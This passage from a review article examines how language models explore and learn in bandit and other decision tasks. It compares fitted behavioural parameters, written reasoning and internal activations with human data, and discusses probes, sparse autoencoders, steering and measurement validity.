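| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 → 1.10 | 19.7 → 15.7 | −4.2 → −2.9 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
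| People | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 1,509 |
| UCB | 1.40 | 14.7 | −10.0 | 2,308 |

In the stable task, reasoning raised both φ and β in all five models. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost exactly matched the human values, while DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini showed more directed exploration than people. A second formula, which handles uncertainty differently, also showed more directed exploration with reasoning in all five models. Changing the sampling temperature had little effect on the estimates, so it probably doesn't explain the shift.

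With more exploration, three of the five models played worse, as measured by regret. The two arms' average payoffs typically differ by about 11 points, and single payoffs vary by only about 3, so one try of each arm usually reveals the better one. Going back to the worse arm after that loses more points than the extra information is worth. When the researchers extended the game to 300 rounds, the models with the most advanced reasoning came close to UCB's regret.

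The results on the drifting task were the opposite. Reasoning cut regret by 31% to 59%, and three of the models came within about 170 points of people. But every model's φ stayed negative, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the models fail to explore effectively in a directed way. This conclusion is doubtful, because UCB adds an explicit bonus for uncertainty and also has a negative φ, of −10.

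UCB gets this score because its formula assumes that payoffs are fixed, while the choice model assumes that they drift. UCB continues to avoid an arm with a long, poor record. In the choice model, S for a neglected arm grows every round, so avoiding that arm looks like a dislike of uncertainty. The language models may also have assumed fixed payoffs, since their prompt mentions only "uncertain rewards over time". Zhang and colleagues note that both UCB and the models committed to certain arms early, as if payoffs were fixed. Telling the models that payoffs drift would show whether they lack directed exploration or misunderstood the game.

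A further check by Zhang and colleagues gives reason for caution about φ in general. They simulated an algorithm that picks at random on a set share of rounds and otherwise takes the arm with the best average. Although this algorithm never seeks out unfamiliar arms, its fitted φ rose from −4.5 to 27 as the share of random picks rose from 10% to 90%. The claim that reasoning brings models near human levels in the stable task but not in the drifting one therefore depends heavily on the formula. Judged by regret alone, the drifting task was the one where reasoning brought models closer to people.

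### Gathering evidence and using it

In a bandit task, each choice both earns a reward and provides information, so a poor score can come from collecting too little evidence or from misusing it. Guiomar and colleagues separated evidence collection from its use by giving no reward for tests. A player makes 2 to 15 tests, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then names the biased button, gaining 100 points if correct and losing 100 if wrong. The researchers compared 46 people with models that each played at least 1,400 games per setting.

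They also calculated the best possible play. With these probabilities, it is to test whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one, and finally to name the most likely button. This succeeds in 42% of games with two tests and 83% of games with fifteen, or about 68% on average. The optimal player provides a reference for two kinds of loss:

Sampling loss = optimal success − success of an ideal judge given the player's evidence

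Inference loss = success of that judge − the player's actual success

The best way to gather evidence in this game would count as exploitation in a bandit. With two tests and no blocked buttons, a player who retests the first button after a red result and switches only after a green one will give the right final answer 44% of the time, compared with 40% for a player who always moves on to an untested button. A habit of trying neglected options, which often helps in a bandit, would therefore lower accuracy here.

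Eight models played at low and high reasoning effort. High effort reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average and sampling loss by 3.0. The table shows three of the models, with low effort first in each pair.

| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 → 6.4 | 15.6 → 1.9 | 45% → 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 → 4.1 | 11.4 → 1.2 | 49% → 63% |
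| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 → 4.6 | 22.8 → 2.2 | 38% → 61% |

Models with high reasoning effort succeed about as often as people on this task, but they lose points at a different stage. People gather evidence almost perfectly and lose most of their points in the final judgement, while the models judge well but choose worse tests. Grok 3 mini had little to gain from more reasoning, since its inference loss was only 1.7 points at low effort, compared with 2.0 at high effort.

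Sampling matters much less than inference to success in this task, which partly explains why Guiomar and colleagues call the improvement in sampling modest. When they simulated an optimal player whose beliefs had less influence on its final answer, its performance fell by 39 points. Weakening the influence of belief on sampling lowered performance by only 7. High effort reduced the average sampling loss by more than a third, from about 8 points to 5, and the inference loss by almost four fifths. The models also sampled differently. Their score rose from 0.67 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 means always testing the most likely available button.

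The length of the reasoning does not explain the difference. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each test and 2,000 to 5,000 before the final answer, yet the final answer benefited more.

### How the behavioural model describes the change

To find out what had changed, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model that starts from perfect updating and allows specific departures from it. Its rule for the final answer has this form:

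memory of button k = Σ w_u × (change in log belief about k after test u)

P(answer k) ∝ bias_k × exp(κ × memory of k)

A player with equal weights w has perfect memory of the evidence. A "forgetful" player gives recent tests more weight, and a "stubborn" one gives early tests more. The parameter κ sets how strongly the remembered evidence affects the answer. In the 15-test game above, an unbiased player with perfect memory would answer A 44% of the time if κ is 1 and 75% if κ is 3. A similar rule covers the choice of tests, with extra terms for repeating the last button and for avoiding blocked ones.

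High effort usually moved the weights closer to equal, raised κ and reduced repetition. Differences in κ alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss between language models. For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the fitted memory was stubborn, which is consistent with the model's short answer about C's first two results. One game isn't enough to establish that the written text and the fitted memory describe the same process, but it shows how researchers could compare them.

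The model describes players' final answers better than it describes their sampling. Across all players, simulated and real inference losses correlated at 0.95, and sampling losses at 0.75. The model's sampling rule assumes that players rely steadily more on the evidence as a game goes on, so it can't represent a sudden change of plan. The results also come from a single set of probabilities, and a different set could make another way of sampling optimal.

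### Does the text explain the choice?

If the written reasoning is accurate, it can distinguish motives that the choices alone cannot. Zhang and colleagues print two replies in which a model chose the less familiar machine. DeepSeek chose machine 2 for its higher average, having received 10 points from its only try of that machine and an average of 8.5 from two tries of machine 1. Gemini chose machine 1 despite its lower average, explaining that it had tried this machine less and wanted a better estimate. Only Gemini's reason amounts to directed exploration.

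*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested such explanations on a larger scale. In each of ten cycles, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a small batch of experiments, such as combinations of chemicals for a reaction, and a program looked up the real results. The models cited exploration in 92% of the reasoning texts examined. Another language model then rated how strongly each text expressed an intention to explore, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared the ratings with the models' choices.

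The ratings did not correlate with novelty (how far a proposal was from anything already tested) or rarity (how seldom its ingredients had appeared before). They had a weak positive relation with the number of ingredients tried for the first time. Yet 94% of the exploratory ideas mentioned at least one ingredient or setting that the model then included in its batch. Both findings can be true because a model can do what it wrote while changing little. For example, one of the reactions has five components (base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature). If a model writes that it will explore a new ligand and keeps the other four components from its best result, it has followed its plan, but the new proposal is only a fifth of the possible distance from that result.

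The researchers therefore describe a gap between intention and ability, not between intention and action. This description fits one of their reactions badly. GPT-5.4 often described the best ligand, CgMe-PPh, as a possible "high-value exploration target" but then did not select it. The ligand appeared in 5.6% of its selections when the prompt used real chemical names and 48.5% when the same problem had meaningless labels. GPT-5.4 could evidently find and choose this ligand, so the familiar names of the other ligands are a more likely cause of the gap than a lack of ability.

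The ratings are also imprecise. They correlated at only 0.24 with the number of exploratory ideas that a separate analysis found in the same texts. Such noise can hide a real relation between intention and choice, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of rating tracked all three measures of exploration once the models had a statistical tool.

The tool predicts the outcome of every untested candidate, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and ranks the candidates by a method that the model selects. With the tool, the models moved about halfway from avoiding uncertain candidates to behaving like methods designed to seek them, but their results did not reliably improve. Part of the closer match between what the models wrote and what they chose may be almost automatic, because a model that writes that it wants to explore can select an exploratory ranking and the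 tool then finds the distant candidates. This supports the view that the stated intention influences what the model does, but the tool does the difficult part of exploring.

Removing the list of past results but keeping the tool strengthened the match further. A one-sentence instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty had almost no effect on novelty or rarity. With reasoning, the models stayed closer to past candidates than without it. In the stable bandit, reasoning instead made models more willing to try the less familiar machine, so its effect on exploration evidently depends on the task.

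### Knowing the rule and acting greedily

Schmied and colleagues had a more direct way to compare words with actions, because they told the model which rule to follow. In their test of the knowing-doing gap, which ran over 64 games of 50 rounds, Gemma2 27B's UCB calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. Even after a correct calculation, it took the greedy arm in 58% of cases and the right one in only 21%. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

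"Greedy" here means choosing the highest-scoring arm among those already tried, so a greedy choice can be wrong only if an untried arm has the highest score. That arm keeps the highest score for as long as the model avoids it, so reluctance to try one new arm can produce dozens of errors. When the researchers made the model try every arm at the start, its regret came close to UCB's. The model's weakness was apparently in trying unknown arms, not in using information about known ones.

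Even so, written reasoning made the Gemma2 models explore more. In games with ten arms, they tried about a quarter of the arms without reasoning. With reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones tried 65%. Written reasoning can therefore change a model's choices without being an accurate account of them.

### A revealed strategy or a recalled algorithm?

One interpretation is that reasoning lets a model carry out a strategy that it already has but cannot carry out in one token. If so, reasoning should make the model apply the same strategy more accurately. The sharper final answers in the button task fit this view. The stable bandit results fit it less well, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 seem to have changed strategy, showing no preference for the less familiar arm without reasoning and a strong one with it.

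Reasoning may instead let the model recall a procedure from its training, such as counting successes or adding a bonus for uncertainty, and apply it step by step. If so, the model should also make that procedure's typical mistakes. The early commitment in the drifting bandit resembles UCB's, but four of the five models had lower regret than UCB when they reasoned, so those four can't simply have been running textbook UCB.

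Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma2 2B to imitate games played by UCB, once with written reasoning and once without, and both versions came close to UCB's regret. A model can therefore follow a learned algorithm without written reasoning. But when they trained the model on its own rewards without reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Written reasoning seems to matter most when the weights do not already produce the strategy directly.

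The two interpretations predict different choices when a familiar procedure gives the wrong answer. In its long reply, gpt-oss-20b chose A because A had the larger share of red results, 75% against 71%. This rule agreed with the correct calculation here, but it would fail if one button had turned red in its only test and another in eight tests out of nine. The first button has the larger share of reds, but the evidence for the second is about 12 times as strong. If a model favours the second button in one-token answers and switches to the first after reasoning, the written procedure has replaced its earlier rule. If it favours the second button both times and only becomes more consistent, that supports the revealing view.

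Researchers also need to check whether the written procedure produces the choice. They could let a model write its tally, change one number so that a different arm comes out ahead, and have the model continue from there. If the model switches to that arm, the text is part of how it decides. If the choice stays the same, the model may have detected the error or reached its answer before it finished writing. Changing the history to match would help distinguish these explanations, because the altered tally would then be correct.

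## Do internal computations match the strategy that choices suggest?

Choices alone often fit several strategies. In the planet game, for example, both greedy play and habit could explain why the models rarely switched planets. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also record the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. A signal in those numbers that tracks the rewards from planet X would favour greedy play, while one that tracks how often the model has chosen X would favour habit.

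The computation may also match neither of the strategies that psychologists usually compare. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. The network stored intermediate results alongside its record of past experience and used those results to choose. This method fits neither of the standard labels for strategies in the two-step task, model-free and model-based.

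### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 activations per token. A single activation often contributes to many unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one is rarely useful.

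Researchers commonly get around this in two ways. One is to train a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict a chosen quantity, such as the number of rewards from planet X, from the activations. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the activations as a sum of separate signals, with only a few active at once. Researchers then check whether any of these signals rises and falls with the chosen quantity.

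Both methods show what information someone can decode from the activations, not what the model uses. A probe might recover the current trip number even if that number has no effect on the choice. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) draws this distinction and describes a test of use called activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces some activations with those from a different prompt and checks whether the answer changes. Experimenters can also set a signal to zero, hold it at a fixed value, or add a pattern of numbers to the activations (called steering). If the choices change, the altered activations affect them, but the intervention may have damaged something more basic, such as the model's ability to read the prompt.

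### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 70B for the temporal-difference (TD) error, which many learning algorithms use. It measures how far the outcome of a choice, including the opportunities it opened up, differs from what the player expected:

δ = r + γ × max Q(next) − Q(chosen)

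new Q(chosen) = Q(chosen) + α × δ

Here r is the immediate reward, max Q(next) is the estimated value of the best option now available, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future reward. The Rescorla–Wagner error is the same formula without the middle term.

In the main task, a simplified two-step game, Llama went left or right and saw an apple or an orange, which earned no points. It then went left or right again and received points. Suppose a player values the first move left at 2 points. It moves left, sees the apple and knows that the best move from there is worth 8. With the study's settings of γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 8 − 2 = 5.92, and the value of moving left rises to 2.59. Without the 0.99 × 8 term, the error is 0 − 2 = −2, and the value falls to 1.8 even though the move led towards 8 points. A TD signal should therefore jump when the apple appears,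 before any points arrive.

Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random moves in the first seven episodes, and scored clearly above chance. A learning model that looks ahead predicted its choices better than one that counts only immediate points. The difference is too large to be luck, but the better model made a typical choice only 2% to 3% more probable. A third model, which simply repeats frequent moves, did worse than guessing. It was a weak comparison, because a repetition model with adjustable strength could always match guessing by setting the strength to zero. Llama may well combine value learning with habit, and Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition.

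They then trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and each task, and looked for signals that matched the TD error. In the other two tasks, Llama made predictions instead of playing. In one, it predicted the moves of a simple learning program in a 5 × 5 grid. In the other, it predicted the next word in a random walk through 15 linked words, with no rewards.

| Task | Correlation of the matching signals with the TD error | Effect of setting the signals to zero |
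|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | 0.58 (one signal, layer 34) | Llama earns less and its choices look less like the learner's |
| Predicting moves in a grid | At least 0.75 (four signals) | Llama predicts the moves less accurately |
| Predicting the next word | 0.60 (one signal, layer 64) | Accuracy falls from 24.3% to 18.9% |

A correlation of 0.58 means the signal shares about a third of its variation with the TD error. The signal also jumped when the experimenters changed the rewards or the effects of a move halfway through a game. A signal that only tracked surprise would also jump, but surprise explains the signals in the word task poorly, where its best correlation with any signal was 0.18. The TD error in that task is about which words will come up, so a match there is evidence of a general way of learning to predict, not of learning from reward.

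The interventions are the stronger part of the evidence. Setting the signal to zero in the two-step game hurt Llama's performance, and holding it at −10 weakened the match between later layers and the learner's values. As a control, the researchers switched off the signal in the same layer that correlated least with the TD error, and Llama's choices stayed as close to the learner's as before. The autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations therefore can't alone explain the change. But Llama may hardly use the control signal in the game. Switching off any signal it relies on, such as one that distinguishes apples from oranges, could also lower its score and make its choices less like the learner's.

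A more specific test would try both raising and lowering the signal after a particular move. If the signal works as a TD error, raising it after a move to the left should make Llama more likely to go left next time, and lowering it should make that less likely.

In the grid task, the researchers also changed the rewards in the text. Llama predicted the moves better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was not just continuing a familiar sequence of moves. Swapping plus and minus signs hurt its predictions less than removing the rewards. With swapped signs, the goal is still the only square with a different number, so Llama may have used the rewards partly as landmarks, which is a sensible way to predict someone else's moves but doesn't require learning which squares are good.

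Together, these results support the view that Llama 3 70B plays this two-step game with this prompt by learning values. The prompt opens by telling Llama that it is "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", which may have led it to use the textbook method. Each task had its own autoencoders, so the results don't show that Llama uses the same TD signal in all three.

### Uncertainty and empowerment in an exploration game

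Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, used similar tools to explain why models explore badly. Their task was Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players combine elements to discover new ones, starting with water, fire, earth and air. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average and Llama 3.1 70B found 25.

The researchers scored each element on uncertainty and empowerment. Uncertainty is √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how often the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used nine times scores 0.68. Empowerment is an element's potential to lead to further discoveries. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. People's choices depended on both, while Llama's depended mostly on uncertainty.

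In Llama, uncertainty correlated most strongly with a signal in layer 2 (0.73), and empowerment with one in layer 72 (0.55). The signal that best predicted Llama's choices was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues infer that the model chooses before it has processed empowerment, and so thinks "too fast".

The order of the layers is weak evidence for this. Llama has 80 layers, so information in layer 72 can still affect the answer. The uncertainty score depends on how often an element appears among past attempts, a simple property of the text that an early layer might detect. If Llama prefers little-used elements, any signal that tracks past use will also predict its choices, even if later layers determine the choice. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the best signal for choice was in layer 15, after uncertainty (layer 7) but before empowerment (layer 22).

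The interventions mostly made the models play worse. When the researchers zeroed the empowerment signal in the 70B model, empowerment influenced its choices even less, as expected if the model uses that signal. Zeroing the uncertainty signal made most of the model's answers invalid, leaving too few valid ones to analyse. This shows that the early uncertainty signal matters for playing at all, but not that it drives exploration. In the 8B model, the same intervention reduced the influence of uncertainty and lowered performance.

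Pan and colleagues also tried strengthening the signals, but no setting improved the 70B model's play. Multiplying the empowerment signal by 1.5 did the least harm. They attribute the failure to the design of such models, but a rough intervention could fail for simpler reasons. For example, doubling one signal in one layer may produce activations unlike any in training.

### Decoding the choices of gpt-oss-20b

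Guiomar and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b's activations with a fitted model of its behaviour. They recorded the activations in 50 games of the button task at each level of reasoning effort and averaged them over the last five tokens of reasoning before each choice. Probes predicted the choice with an R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction.

They then followed one 15-test game in which the evidence pointed to button C until about test 11 and to A afterwards. At high effort, the activations at first resembled those of typical C choices, moved away from them at test 12, and settled near those of typical A choices from test 14. At low effort, they stayed near those of typical C choices throughout. Both patterns match the fitted behavioural model, in which memory resists change only at low effort.

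Guiomar and colleagues state that this analysis is correlational. They changed no activations and traced only one game in this way. By the time of the recordings, the reasoning may already have named the button in its last words, so a probe could succeed by detecting a letter that the model has just written. Probes trained at one effort level failed almost completely at the other, so the two levels don't share one simple internal code for the choice.

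Another study of gpt-oss-20b shows why interventions are necessary. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate what the model represented about its situation, and measured how far each action fell short of the best one given that information. Reasoning reduced this shortfall from 0.47 to 0.27 on their scale of inferred value. But the probes identified the model's exact location less often after reasoning (13%) than before (35%), so a clearer internal representation of the grid does not explain the better actions.

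When the researchers inserted reasoning text from a different decision, the model's action followed the inserted text. Editing the activations gave them only limited control over the action. The written reasoning therefore helped to produce the action, while much of the information that probes could decode had little demonstrated influence on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar result in strategic games, where pushing a model's decoded beliefs towards the truth did not reliably change its actions.

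### Steering exploration

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) tried to change exploration directly in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*. They gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B two-button bandit tasks. Mixtral wrote a short thought before each choice and usually settled on one button after a few rounds, even when both gave the same average reward. Raising the sampling temperature hardly changed this.

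To find a direction for steering, they generated 25 replies to each of many game records and measured how evenly the choices were split. They then averaged the activations, giving more weight to records that left Mixtral undecided. Adding this average during new games made the choices more even and made words such as "variance" and "uncertainty" frequent in the thoughts. Adding the same numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the direction mattered, not just the size of what was added. A direction found in games with buttons also worked in games with slot machines, and the method worked on a second open model, DBRX.

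Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model represents uncertainty about its decisions. However, Mixtral was mostly undecided in the early rounds, so the direction may partly encode how short the history is. Comparing clear and ambiguous records of the same length would separate uncertainty from history length. Steering that makes choices more even also doesn't necessarily cause directed exploration. For that, it would have to increase choices of the less familiar machine in particular, which could be tested, for example, in the unequal games of the horizon task.

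Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, steered a different kind of exploration. They had five small open models list animals and counted how often the models switched categories, such as from farm animals to sea animals. Steering raised this rate in Gemma-2-9B from 29% to 70%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 7%. Random directions served as a control. The task has no rewards, and it is unknown whether the same direction would affect choices in a bandit task.

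In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a task closer to reward learning, in which an assistant guesses a hidden writing rule and receives +1 or −1. They derived a direction from the difference between Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the text satisfied the rule. On mathematics problems, steering towards the "low value" end of this direction made Qwen question its approach more often, and steering towards the other end made it persist.

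The value signal also responded to irrelevant words. The researchers trained copies of Qwen to prefer a certain word, such as "accordion". When asked to use that word in function and variable names, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as they did when steered towards high value. A genuine value signal can therefore still respond to surface patterns, since a word with no bearing on the task can raise it.

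### Controls for a stronger test

In a bandit task, an experimenter could keep a model's past choices, shuffle the rewards among the rounds, and recalculate the TD errors. A true TD signal should follow the new errors, whereas a signal for the round number or for repeated names should change little.

Changing the labels would separate value from the meaning of words. Austin and colleagues showed that names alone can determine a model's choices. If an arm called "Highest Reward" gives a reward of 25 and one called "Lowest Reward" gives 75, then after trying both, the model should represent the first as less valuable than the second. An autoencoder or probe trained with one set of names should also work with another. If it has to be retrained for every cover story, the researchers may have found a different signal each time.

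After an intervention, the experimenter should let the model keep playing and add its new choices and rewards to the record. If steering changes trip 4 from planet X to planet Y but trip 5 still uses the old history, the experiment leaves out what the model would have learned on Y. Demircan and colleagues let Llama keep playing in the two-step game, as Rahn and colleagues did with Mixtral, but the tests with grids and words used fixed sequences.

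In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had models exchange messages and play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Removing one component from layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 7B raised the rate at which the model switched actions from 6% to 70%. Each choice was still close to certain, but a researcher who saw only the switching rate could have mistaken the alternation for random exploration. Lorè and colleagues did not remove random components for comparison, so removing some other component might have had a similar effect.

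Outside researchers can't run any of these tests on a closed model, because the provider returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but doesn't let them read or change the activations. In Little Alchemy 2, OpenAI's o1 discovered 177 elements, more than four times the human average, and relied on empowerment more than people did. Pan and colleagues couldn't look inside o1 for the source of this success, as they could for the source of poor exploration in the Llama models. A TD signal in Llama 3 70B is a reason to look for one in GPT-5, but only OpenAI, or someone with its permission, can do so.

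## Do the results carry over to other tasks and real decisions?

Researchers can observe only the behaviour of a closed model, so the best evidence that it has a decision strategy is that it behaves the same way in other settings. A model that explores in a bandit task should also explore when the task is reworded, in a different task, and when it picks suppliers for a firm. Psychologists have run similar checks on people and found that behaviour in many well-established tasks carried over poorly.

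### How well the tasks agree in people

The most thorough data are on risk. Frey and colleagues (2017) measured people's risk preference in 39 ways, including behavioural tasks, questions about how often people took risks, and questions about their attitudes. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports that measures of the same kind correlated at only 0.08 to 0.20 on average, and measures of different kinds at 0.03 to 0.13. Even at 0.20, one measure accounts for 4% of the variation in another, so a person who takes risks in one task may well be cautious in the next.

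Frey and colleagues did extract a general risk factor from all the measures. Its retest reliability over six months was 0.85, higher than that of any behavioural task, according to *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, also found behavioural tasks considerably less stable than self-reports. For exploration, *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* found very little agreement between behavioural measures.

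Some of this disagreement is measurement error. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe between two tests is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the three bandit tasks that Witte and colleagues used, the reliability of directed exploration was at most 0.51. Even if all three tasks measured exactly the same thing, we would expect no pair to correlate above 0.51, and the limit would be lower for some pairs. The highest correlation between tasks, 0.39, may therefore be about as high as measurement error allows. The other two, 0.12 and 0.17, are probably too low for measurement error alone to explain.

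A task can also produce a dependable effect and still be bad at telling people apart, which Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, describe as a common problem with cognitive tasks. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. The mismatch slows people down so dependably that a small sample is enough to show it, but individual scores often change a lot between sessions. The reason lies in how reliability works:

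reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

If people's true delays have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20, reliability is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, whether the average delay is 50 milliseconds or 200. Similarly, if nearly every language model commits too early in a bandit task, that is a solid finding about models, but the task may still be useless for ranking them.

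### Scores that follow the answer labels

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reports the largest test of such rankings. The researchers gave 56 chat models 29 instruments, five from a personality questionnaire and 24 from the battery that Frey and colleagues used, to test whether models differ in the trait being measured or only in a tendency to pick one end of the scale or one label.

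Suppose a model chooses between a safe and a risky gamble, labelled A and B. When B is the risky one, the model picks B 90% of the time. When A is the risky one, it picks B 80% of the time, so it takes the risk 20% of the time. Averaged across the two labellings, it takes the risk 55% of the time, which is close to neutral, but it picks B 85% of the time, 35 percentage points above an even split. An experimenter who always labelled the risky gamble B would conclude that the model is very risk-seeking.

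Questionnaires allow the same check if some items are reversed, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with the first tend to disagree with the second, so their average answers to the two kinds of item correlate negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits. Across the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues convert each correlation ρ into the share of the differences that comes from bias:

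share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

This gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Bias also made the models look consistent. On instruments with few or no reversed items, a model's answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61, which would normally suggest a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero.

*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion: four older models generally met the usual standards of validity on a questionnaire about shopping recommendations. But all 13 statements were positive, and the models could see their earlier answers, the first of which the researchers had chosen at random. A model could produce much of the consistency by repeating the same level of agreement, although that alone would not separate the questionnaire's three topics.

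The result from Meyer and colleagues applies less directly to decision tasks. The figure of 81% to 90% comes only from the personality questionnaire. Only three of the 29 instruments are choice tasks, and none of those involves learning from feedback. In one of them, the risky gamble changed position exactly when the problems changed from gains to losses. Many people prefer a sure gain but will gamble to avoid a loss, so a model with that preference could pick the same letter throughout and look biased. The researchers included tasks with feedback, such as the balloon task, only in an additional analysis. For that analysis, they gave the models the records of 1,507 people and read off the probabilities of the next answer, rather than having the models play.

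The proprietary models showed about half as much bias as the open ones (0.23 versus 0.48, compared with 0.09 for the average person), and they answered the risk instruments without reasoning. The study is therefore strong evidence against personality profiles based on unbalanced questionnaires, and a good reason to check bandit results for the same imbalance. The planet task is unbalanced in this way, because X was the better planet whenever the two differed.

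### Three tasks, five models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, did use tasks with feedback. They gave three classic tests to five models and to 360 people, with 120 people per test:

- In the Iowa Gambling Task, a four-armed bandit, players draw cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks pay more per card but have penalties large enough to make them worse overall.
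- In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten red and blue boxes, guess which colour hides a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their score.
- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task is the card-matching game that Centaur also played. Here the hidden rule changes after eight correct matches in a row.

All five models beat people on the Iowa task, three did on the Cambridge task and four on the Wisconsin task. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are close to optimal but learn differently from people, though both claims need qualification.

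In the Cambridge task, "optimal" means maximising the average score, which requires betting 95% of one's points every time. Suppose a player starts with 100 points, always faces six red boxes and four blue ones, and wins six of ten rounds by betting on red. Betting 95% each time leaves 100 × 1.95⁶ × 0.05⁴ = 0.03 points. Betting 25% leaves 100 × 1.25⁶ × 0.75⁴ = 121 points. The average for the larger bet is high only because a few lucky players win enormous amounts. People bet about 25% at these odds and more at better ones, which is sensible for anyone who wants a good typical result. The models adjusted their bets to the odds much less than people did.

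On the Wisconsin task, four of the models made more "perseverative" errors (applying the old rule after a change) than other errors, while people made fewer. But even a perfect player makes one perseverative error at nearly every change, because players aren't told when the rule changes. So a player who makes few other errors will show the same pattern as the models without being rigid. The remaining evidence for non-human learning comes mostly from fitted parameters, which can mislead if the formula leaves out something the player does.

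The study also allows a comparison between tasks. In the table, loss aversion is a parameter fitted to the Iowa choices.

| Model | Iowa: loss aversion compared with people | Cambridge: typical bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No clear difference | Below 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Higher | Below 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Higher | Above 60% |
| o4-mini | Higher | About 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Higher | About 90% |

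Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek look cautious in the Iowa task but bold when betting on known odds. These results are compatible, because a model can avoid losses while learning about the decks and still bet boldly when it knows the odds. But their caution in the Iowa task would have been a poor predictor of their bets.

Li and colleagues also tested up to 19 variants per task, including rewordings, that changed the temperature, the payoffs, the setting or the role given to the model. The main patterns held, but the researchers ran these variants only on GPT-4o, so it is unknown whether the differences between the five models would hold if the tasks were reworded.

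### Where patterns do carry over

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that held across quite different tasks. On classic psychology questions, larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences, such as choices between gambles, but more accurate answers about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The same split appeared when models forecast a series of numbers and when they decided how much to invest in stocks after seeing price charts, which only six of the 12 models could read. The study compared small and large models as groups, so it doesn't show that one model's score on the questions predicts how that model invests.

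For individual models, there is better evidence that results carry over to new problems of the same kind. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning, and fitted a separate regression to each model's choices on each theme (drugs, policy and software). The regressions predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. Because each regression covered only one theme, this figure does not show that a model's priorities carry over from drugs to software.

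The models also named the attribute they said had mattered most. Their answer matched the most influential attribute in the regression only 61.0% of the time, and some but not all of the mismatches were near-ties. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, the researchers removed one attribute from the prompt. The choice changed in 59% of cases when they removed the regression's most influential attribute, and in 36% when they removed the one the model had named. Past choices are therefore a better guide to a model's next choice than its own account of its priorities, at least in problems of this kind.

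### Testing one bandit claim properly

Lin has proposed a "dual-validity framework", which requires that a score measure what its name implies and that the experiment justify any conclusion about cause and effect. Researchers need the least evidence when they use a model only as a tool, such as for sorting texts, and more when they describe the model's own behaviour, use it as a stand-in for people, or treat it as a theory of how people think.

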